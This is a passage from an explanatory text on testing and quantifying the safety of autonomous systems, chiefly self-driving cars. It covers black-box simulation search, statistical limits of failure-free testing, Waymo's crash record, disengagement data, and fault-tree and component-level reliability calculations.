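The collision counts may also include cases where another car swerved into the one under test, because Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from the full range that the simulator accepts. Someone still has to decide which of the 122 collisions a careful driver would have avoided. Foresee doesn't estimate how likely each variation is, so it performs only the first of the three tasks.

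### Reasons for leaving the box closed

The main alternative is formal verification, in which a program proves that a mathematical model of the system can never break a rule. A proof covers every possible run, which simulation cannot do. But the prover must account for everything the system might do, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of it. Corso and colleagues note that such proofs have succeeded for small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. A black-box search only has to run the network, whatever its size. It also works on a supplier's product whose code is secret, as in the ACAS X study.

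A more important advantage for judging a whole system is that black-box testing searches for collisions, or whatever else the engineers have defined as failure. It therefore ignores errors that the rest of the system masks and catches those that build up. This advantage depends on a good definition of failure.

Even with both advantages, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none is possible. Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

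### Failures that the search misses

A search that learns from the failures it finds tends to keep testing near them. Moss and colleagues measured this effect on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other. When they used only the rule that refines the edge of a known region, the estimated failure probability was wrong by 94 per cent after 90 tests. With all three rules, including the one that explores uncertain conditions, the error was less than 4 per cent.

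Importance sampling can miss a failure region without the result showing it. Suppose a system fails in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million, and the proposal concentrates on the first way, producing the second only once in 10,000 runs. After 100 runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that the second way has not occurred. The estimate is then close to one in two million, half the true value, and its calculated error is misleadingly small. If the second way does occur once, that run has a weight of 0.005 and raises the estimate to about fifty times the true value. Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as a sign of a bad proposal, but this large weight appears only if the rare run occurs.

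Exploring more evenly helps when few conditions vary. The runway study needed 250,000 grid points for two conditions, and six conditions at the same spacing would need more than 10¹⁶. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day and the aircraft's roll angle, but acknowledge that more conditions would require other ways of choosing the points.

Using more than one search program also helps, since different programs miss different failures. Naziri and Stocco first ran an established tool called DriveFuzz, then ran Foresee on the drives in which DriveFuzz had found no failure. In the best case, they found 94 per cent more failures than with DriveFuzz alone.

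A search cannot find failures that depend on a disturbance its designers left out. In the ACAS X study, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a near collision that began with a bad sensor reading or a pilot ignoring an instruction.

### The assumed distribution

Estimates of failure probability depend on the model *p* as much as on the system. Suppose a runway detector fails whenever the angle of approach is above 4.5 degrees, and the engineers assume that the angle follows a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is then three standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is 0.13 per cent. If pilots actually vary more and the standard deviation is 0.75, the limit is only two standard deviations above the mean, and the same detector has a failure probability of 2.3 per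 cent, 17 times as high.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate largely depends on the choice of distribution, and recommend learning it from recorded flights. This works well for the middle of the distribution, but the extreme conditions that cause most failures are rare in any record, so engineers have to extrapolate where the estimate is most sensitive.

The failures don't depend on the distribution in this way. An approach at 5 degrees makes this detector fail regardless of how common such approaches are. A list of failures is therefore more trustworthy than an estimated probability of failure, and developers can start repairing the detector before choosing the right distribution.

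### From the simulator to the road

Even a correct list of failures may include some that occur only in the simulator, or miss some that occur only outside it. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella measured both kinds of mismatch in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They built a copy of the car and track in a simulator and matched the camera's height and field of view. They disturbed the camera images with blur, artificial fog, noise and other corruptions at five levels of strength, and scored each lap by how early and how badly the car left the track.

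The researchers compared 285 pairs of laps, each with one simulated lap and one real lap. The score was the same in 58 per cent of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27 per cent, and the simulated car did worse in 15 per cent.

A second kind of test used adversarial images, which contain a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated and real results agreed in 20 of 36 pairs, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. The researchers suggest that noise in real images makes such patterns less effective. A simulator can therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary blur and overestimate that of deliberate attacks, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

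These percentages don't isolate the effect of the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, using images from that environment, whereas a car company would normally run the same software in both. They also drove each lap only once, and two real laps under the same conditions might have differed too. The gap could be larger or smaller for a full-sized car in traffic.

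The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that it had passed in simulation. To find these failures without repeating all 86 tests, the researchers measured the uncertainty of the network's predictions in the simulator. They switched off random parts of the network, repeated each prediction and recorded how much the results varied. The half of the tests with the highest uncertainty contained 21 of the 25 failures. A company with a limited budget for track testing could start with the simulated passes that had the highest uncertainty.

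### Explaining a crash from outside

A black-box search can find a crash without showing what caused it. If a simulated car drives among 15 obstacles and hits one, the engineers do not know which of the other 14 contributed. Two papers from 2026 show how to find out by rerunning the simulator, still without looking inside the system.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain a car's crash by removing some of the obstacles, repeating the run and checking whether the car still hits the same one. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does so if any one of them is removed.

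A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a failure but may not help them prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues therefore add the necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. In their example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles left on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
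|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacle 3 is part of a sufficient explanation, but removing it alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Obstacles 1 and 3 together form a necessary explanation, although the two alone could not cause this crash.

Testing every combination soon requires many runs, since 15 obstacles have 32,768 subsets. Elimelech and colleagues first try random removals and use the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. An obstacle has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone changes the outcome, 1/2 if a second obstacle must also be removed, and so on. Their program then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and finally discards any that are unnecessary. With 200 random removals, this took a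 median of 399 runs in total for crashes with 15 obstacles, compared with 1,152 for a systematic search. In all 32 crashes they studied, the explanation had as few obstacles as the one from the systematic search, typically two or three.

Yaacov and colleagues tested necessary explanations in two driving simulators, using scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. Their guided search needed about 50 to 2,300 runs, depending on the track, and always fewer than a systematic search. They then repaired scenes by moving only the obstacles identified in the explanations. Within 400 runs, this avoided the original crash in every scene in the simpler simulator and in most scenes in the more realistic one. Random changes also avoided every crash in the simpler simulator but altered the scenes more.

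These methods partly answer the complaint that black-box testing doesn't reveal causes. They were demonstrated in deterministic simulations with stationary obstacles. In traffic, removing one car changes how the others drive, so the switches would no longer be independent. A changed outcome may also still be unsafe, because the definition of a necessary explanation is satisfied if the car hits a different obstacle instead.

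The explanations also don't locate the fault inside the system. In the 2004 vocabulary, the obstacles activate a fault somewhere in the car, perhaps in a network that never learned to steer through such a gap. Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to generate many similar crashes for retraining the network. To learn which module is at fault, they still have to look inside the system, for instance by running MoDitector on the reproduced crash.

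## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

A failure probability from a simulator depends on how common the engineers assume each condition to be. Operating the real system removes that assumption, because fog, roadworks and reckless drivers occur as often as they really do. Engineers can estimate the failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, by dividing the number of failures by the exposure, which is the amount of use in miles, hours or tasks. This works well for a delivery robot that gets stuck twice a day. But when failures are rare, even a long trial may contain none, and the engineers have to work out what they can conclude from that.

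### The 3/t bound

Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the probability of such a record is e^(−*λt*). Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which e^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so

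*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *t* ≈ 3/*t*

A robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a failure rate of at most 3 per 1,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. One failure in that time would have raised the bound to 4.7 per 1,000 hours, and two would have raised it to 6.3.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the same rule in reverse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in a million hours, its owner needs 3 million hours of operation without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the owner needs 4.6 million.

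### One failure in a billion flights

Engineers have traditionally wanted critical aircraft software to have a failure probability as low as one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for a 10-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, calculated what this means for testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software that only just meets the target runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Running several copies at once shortens the wait:

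| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than 10 copies. The table also understates the testing needed, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. By the 3/*t* rule, testing without a failure would have to last three times as long as the table shows, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

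Developers repair faults as testing reveals them, so the finished program should fail less often than it did in testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair divided the failure probability by about four. A flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input, which the program would reach after 23 repairs.

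But developers can repair a fault only after testing reveals it, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered a much slower system that receives one input a minute and that engineers can test at a thousand times its normal speed. The waits were still between 19 and 66 years.

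The statistician Bev Littlewood found diminishing returns in every set of debugging data that his research centre had analysed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command and control system for which a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure. Reaching an estimate of 289 seconds took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

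A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the record from before the repair puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England acts only on demand, so its testers could count demands instead of hours. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, and engineers carried out a test of that size. Ashmore (2014) points out in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that some software has few enough possible inputs to test them all. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million,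 and a 32-core computer could try them all within a day. Software that interprets images from a car's camera can't be tested this way, because nobody could list every scene the camera might record.

These are limits on what testing can demonstrate before a system enters service. Engineers may well build a system that is more reliable than they can prove, and Littlewood notes that some systems have since shown very high reliability in use.

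### Even odds

The 3/*t* bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Someone about to rely on the system may prefer to know how likely it is to run for the next *s* hours without failing. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to show that a system which has run for *t* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *t* without failing.

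A short derivation starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, which is one way to express having little prior knowledge. After *t* clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives each rate *λ* a probability density of *t*e^(−*λt*). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−*λs*), over all these rates gives

P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* = *t*, this is one half. For a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, the system needs to have run for 19,000 hours without failure. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, it needs 10¹⁰ hours, the same number that Butler and Finelli reached without Bayes' theorem.

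Treating all failure rates as equally plausible is pessimistic because it gives so much weight to high rates. An engineer with good reason to expect a low rate would calculate better odds from the same record.

### How far a car must drive

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous car is no worse, the 3/*t* rule requires

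3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. This is the best-known figure from a study by the RAND Corporation, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The RAND study, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concluded that the necessary distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. Test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not demonstrate a car's safety before its release.

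Strigini has defended this reasoning on a mailing list for safety engineers. Jones (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* as noting that it assumes the system and its use don't change, and that it applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Both conditions matter for the driverless cars now on the road.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo publishes the mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The last row uses the national death rate.

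| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Is the difference clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes, 95% fewer |
| Death | About 3 | Not published separately | No, too few miles |

With 183 injury crashes, chance could shift the Waymo figure by about 14 per cent either way, far less than the gap. Waymo had only three serious crashes, but even if that was luck and the expected number was nine, it would still be far below 58. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller fleet's mileage and the size of the difference, so it matters less than it seems to that Waymo's mileage is marginal next to the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos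 accidentes* (2026) points out.

Even a record of no deaths would not quite have been enough to show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than the national average. If they were exactly as deadly as the average, they would have had about a 5.2 per cent chance of causing no deaths over this distance. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough benchmark for city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

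The data also include too few crashes of some kinds to support a conclusion. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected 13, and 19 such "secondary" crashes, compared with an expected 30. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for the approximately 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This is the most debatable adjustment, but the injury result doesn't depend much on it. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The independent IIHS study also found a wide gap, though its sample was much smaller.

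Some evidence also bears on Koopman and Widen's objection that a robotaxi fleet may owe its record to modern braking systems. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Better cars therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference.

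So mileage alone can now demonstrate safety with respect to injuries, at least for this fleet on these streets. But Waymo gathered most of this evidence by running a public service, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. A new company that has driven no miles still faces the problem that Kalra and Paddock described.

### Counts without mileage

The public often sees crash counts without the mileage needed to interpret them. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crashes per mile fell. The fleet was driving much more. Waymo was also involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Without each company's mileage, nobody can tell how much of that share is due to the size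 of Waymo's fleet.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that researchers cannot compare the companies because most do not disclose their mileage. The IIHS researchers identified crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

The definition of a crash matters too. Companies must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. Both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour in 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes for which the company could estimate the change. Most human drivers would not call the police about such a small impact.

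Even when the mileage is available, an analyst can divide the wrong count by it. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts one event each time one of its cars crashes, so its rate is comparable with the rate for crashed vehicles. If an analyst compared it with the rate for crashes, a fleet that drove like everyone else would appear to crash nearly 80 per cent more often than they do.

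### Disengagements and clusters

Before companies had enough crashes to analyse, many people judged test cars by their disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies had reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
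|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the lowest rate per mile of the four, despite having the highest raw count. Pony AI had the lowest raw count, but its rate per mile was nearly three times Waymo's.

Waymo's disengagement rate seems to fall by about 2 per cent a month, or 38 per cent between the first month and the last. This fall could be due to chance if the monthly figures vary enough. The usual model, a Poisson distribution, assumes that disengagements happen independently, so the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo's counts had about twice this variance, so the 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Clustering can cause the extra variance, for instance if one software version or a season of roadworks produces many disengagements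 at once.

To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of the monthly trend by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. The trend is −0.021, 1.3 times the new standard error, so it is not distinguishable from zero. The data are compatible with anything from a 70 per cent fall to a 27 per cent rise over the period. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained significant after the same correction. Zoox had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

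The correction is fairly crude. It widens the margin of error without explaining why the events cluster, and it combines all of a company's cars even though some may have had harder routes. Pan and colleagues give modest and sensible advice on Waymo's 2019 data, which is to keep monitoring and not report progress yet.

Clustering also weakens the 3/*t* bound, which assumes that hours are independent. A thousand cars with the same software can all meet the same untested situation in the same week. A month of driving without a failure by the whole fleet is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of failure-free miles spread over several years and every season.

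Disengagements are also a flawed measure of safety because many of them depend on a person's decision to take over. A cautious test driver who takes over early will have more disengagements than a careless one, and there is no disengagement if the driver lets the car pass a stopped school bus. Pan and colleagues warn that disengagement counts omit dangerous behaviour in which nobody intervenes, and that analysts should not add disengagements to collisions as if they were the same kind of event.

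### New software and new roads

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that dividing the data would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Both points are fair for estimating how much the service has affected road safety so far. But for deciding whether to trust the latest release, Littlewood's advice would be to restart the count after each change.

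In March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, according to the Waymo safety update. Suppose a release stays on the road for nine weeks at that pace and covers 36 million miles without a death. The 3/*t* bound on its death rate is 8.3 per 100 million miles, almost eight times the human rate. A record free of serious-injury crashes would be much more informative, since human drivers would have had about seven or eight over the same distance.

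Starting from zero each time is too strict if a release changes only a small part of the software. But a change to one method of prediction can create a new way to fail, as happened with Waymo's release of August 2025. The published mileage also ends in June, and the software has changed since then. Between mid-September and early November 2026, Waymo updated how its cars respond to police officers' hand signals, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

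A record also applies only to the operating domain in which the cars drove. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways until the company took effective action. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones, Land Line reported.

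AutoSpies counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury, so even a crash record that included freeways would have omitted them. The regulator judged the cars by whether they stayed within safe operation, and eleven failures in six weeks is a lot by that criterion.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs a system will meet must have exactly the same distribution as those in its record, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records would probably leave this mode out, so a customer could match every other condition exactly and still see regular failures if the new setting sometimes produced that combination. For cars, the requirement can only be an ideal, because no city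 has exactly the same traffic from one year to the next. But it explains why a bound calculated in Phoenix should be trusted less in a city with snow.

### Starting from what the engineers already know

All these calculations treat the system as a black box, although engineers usually know a good deal about its design and earlier tests. Bayes' theorem can take this knowledge into account, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could honestly state.

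Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one belief, and everything else is assumed to be as unfavourable as that belief allows. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research of this type that combines a system's operating record with evidence that the system contains no faults.

For a car, the belief might be a confidence of *θ* that the death rate is no higher than *ε*, a tenth of the human rate *p*. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a good car has a rate of exactly *ε*. A bad car has a rate only just above *p*, where it is most likely to have a clean record by luck. After *t* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

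*θ*e^(−*εt*) / [*θ*e^(−*εt*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pt*)]

Setting this equal to 95 per cent gives the distance required:

| Initial confidence *θ* | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Compared with the RAND figure, good evidence from design can therefore reduce the driving needed by almost three quarters, while a sceptical assessor needs nearly twice as much. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs none, so the amount of driving required now depends heavily on the assessor's initial belief.

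Littlewood doubts that evidence from design can justify very strong beliefs. Good development practice is necessary, but there is surprisingly little data on how reliable the resulting software is, and it would only give an average for similar projects. For Sizewell B, experts considered the development process, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. In the end, the plant's wider safety case needed only the weaker claim. Expert judgement has a mixed record elsewhere. The service history of recent airliners had supported the claims made for them in advance, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

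### Using minor events to predict serious ones

Companies can also count events that are more common than deaths, such as minor injuries, hard braking or near misses. If deaths and minor crashes normally occur in a known ratio, companies can estimate the death rate much earlier by counting minor crashes.

Estimating serious crashes from the number of injury crashes can be uncertain, as Waymo's figures show. Among human drivers in its comparison, about 1 in 18 injury crashes was serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious or fatal ones, but there were three. One likely reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of their injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

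In this case the prediction erred on the safe side. It could err the other way for a car that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally drives into a construction zone at freeway speed. An analyst can check the ratio for a new system only by waiting for some serious crashes, though far fewer than are needed to estimate their rate directly. Until then, a rise in minor events is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weaker evidence that deaths will also fall.

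Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes caused by human drivers, but it cannot cover crashes that only a computer would cause, because the simulations reconstruct only crashes that human drivers had.

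## Can a system's failure rate be calculated from its parts?

Before a car has driven any miles, a company can test its parts and calculate from the results how often the whole car is likely to fail. BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a simplified example to explain how much testing the method can save.

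In the example, a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) all look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Zero misses in 1,000 tests do not prove that a sensor never fails, so the engineers add one to each count of misses and two to the number of tests. This gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is

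*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 91,000. To get the same estimate by testing the complete car, the engineers would need about 91,000 encounters without a single failure.

Decomposition also shows which part contributes most to the failure rate, so engineers know what to improve. If the company replaces the radar, it can keep its results for the camera and the lidar, whereas Littlewood would restart a driving record from zero. But the large saving in the example comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently.

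### Failure modes and fault trees

Suppose a simpler car has an emergency braking system with four parts: a camera, a radar, a controller and the brakes. The controller activates the brakes if either the camera or the radar detects an obstacle.

For failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the car industry's handbook lists seven ways in which a part can fail, which Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, describe. Applied to the brakes, they might be:

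| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| No function | The brakes do not respond |
| Partial function | They reach only half the force ordered |
| Degraded function | Their force declines over months of wear |
| Intermittent function | They release and grip again during a stop |
| Unintended function | They engage without an order |
| Exceeding function | They brake much harder than ordered |
| Delayed function | They respond a second late |

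For each entry, the analyst records the possible causes and the effect on the car, and decides whether the design needs to change. Campean and colleagues suggest adding "early function" to the list, because engineers might otherwise overlook a correct action that comes too soon.

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. A camera that misses an obstacle then looks harmless, because the radar would still detect it. A fault tree can deal with combinations. In this case the event to avoid is that the car does not brake for an obstacle, which happens if:

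- the controller fails, *or*
- the brakes fail, *or*
- the camera misses the obstacle *and* the radar misses it.

The analyst multiplies probabilities at an "and" and, if they are small, adds them at an "or". Let the controller fail once in 10 million demands, the brakes twice in 10 million, and each sensor once in 10,000. Then

*P* = 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

Halving the camera's failure probability would reduce the total by less than 2 per cent, but halving the brakes' would reduce it by almost a third. An engineer could not learn this from a list of the parts' failure rates, because the camera fails 500 times as often as the brakes.

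Needless braking requires its own fault tree. In this design either sensor can trigger the brakes, so a false alarm from either one causes needless braking, and their false-alarm probabilities add up. BMW's two-out-of-three vote is a compromise, because one sensor alone can neither trigger the brakes nor prevent braking.

Fault trees contain only the causes the analyst thought of, normally failures, so they tend to leave out the unsafe interactions between working parts that STPA is used to find. They also treat each event as either happening or not, which doesn't suit a camera that detects an obstacle late. The car may still brake from 60 kilometres per hour to 10 before it hits the obstacle.

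### From missed objects to collisions

For driverless cars, the hardest probabilities to obtain concern perception, because most missed objects cause no harm. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. In its simplest form, their model is

*λ* = *λ*ₚ × *p*ₛ

where *λ* is the number of collisions per hour, *λ*ₚ the number of serious perception errors per hour, and *p*ₛ the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision.

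They took *p*ₛ from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A car counted as being in a dangerous situation if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was less than five seconds from hitting a slower vehicle:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9 per cent, so about one serious miss in five would lead to a collision. A manufacturer that wants no more than one collision in a million hours can therefore set its perception team a target of no more than about five serious misses in that time.

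Oboril and colleagues also used the model in the other direction. They ran a publicly available lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found serious misses in 17 images, or 12.1 per hour. Multiplying that rate by 0.199 gives one collision every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. The researchers stress that they chose an academic detector for illustration and that a real car would combine several sensors.

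The 25-minute figure also depends on how one counts the misses. The 17 images came from only three separate misses, and counting each miss once would give a collision every 2.3 hours. The researchers plan to include the duration of errors in a later version. They also lacked a large enough set of motorway recordings for the detector, so they combined its errors on other roads with motorway traffic.

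A more basic assumption is that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy spray makes a driver ahead more likely to brake suddenly and a sensor more likely to miss the car, so the true collision rate could be higher than the product. The model also assumes that the planning software makes no mistakes.

### A bound that holds in the worst case

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid the especially tempting assumption that successive images are independent. In its example, a car drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes when its perception system places an obstacle closer than a set distance. The car gets several images of the obstacle before it is too late to stop, and it crashes only if the system overestimates the distance in all of them.

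The probability that several things all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. So, whatever the relationship between the images,

collisions per km ≤ obstacles per km × probability of a miss in one image

where the engineers may choose the image with the lowest probability of a miss. With one obstacle per 100 kilometres and a miss probability of 1 in 1,000, the car has at most one collision per 100,000 kilometres on average.

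Suppose a system has a 10⁻³ probability of missing an obstacle in a single image. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in all five of five images is 10⁻¹⁵. In the worst case, where a miss in one image always means a miss in the others, the probability is 10⁻³, a trillion times higher. Images taken a fraction of a second apart show the same obstacle in nearly the same light, so the actual probability may well be closer to the worst case.

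Even the cautious bound saves a lot of testing. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the car has less than one collision per million kilometres, the engineers could try to show that it meets fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and that its detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. If the true rates are half those limits, about 16,000 test images and 26,500 kilometres of road would give them at least an 80 per cent chance of showing each. With a driving record alone, they would need 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The obstacle count also remains valid when the company changes its detector.

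The optimistic calculation can still show that a car is unsafe. If the system misses obstacles in half of all images, even five independent images leave a 3 per cent chance of a crash per obstacle. With one obstacle per 100 kilometres, that is about 30 collisions per 100,000 kilometres, and the rate would normally be higher if the errors were related.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues present all this as a teaching example. Their car never has to steer, and they treat needless braking as harmless, although on a real road it could cause a rear-end collision.

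### One scenario in BMW's framework

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* replaces fault trees with Bayesian networks to account for late detections. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. For example, the car's speed affects both the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle and the car's braking distance. A computer draws a random speed, then detection distances typical at that speed, and uses them to calculate the speed of any collision and the risk of injury.

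In one worked example, the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle that sticks out into the lane, and the automated car suddenly has to brake. This happens about once in 50 hours. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000, or 1.1 such injuries per million hours. The example takes as its limit the rate for human drivers in all situations together, which is 0.15 per million hours. This one scenario therefore produces more than seven times the total allowed.

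The engineers then varied the inputs to find what caused the risk. More accurate brake control would have made little difference, because most of the risk came from encounters at high speed. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it much less useful to drivers. Recorded drives showed that vehicles usually stuck out into the lane because the neighbouring lane was congested. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it, which brought the risk within the allowance. They would have been unlikely to find this remedy by crash-testing the whole car.

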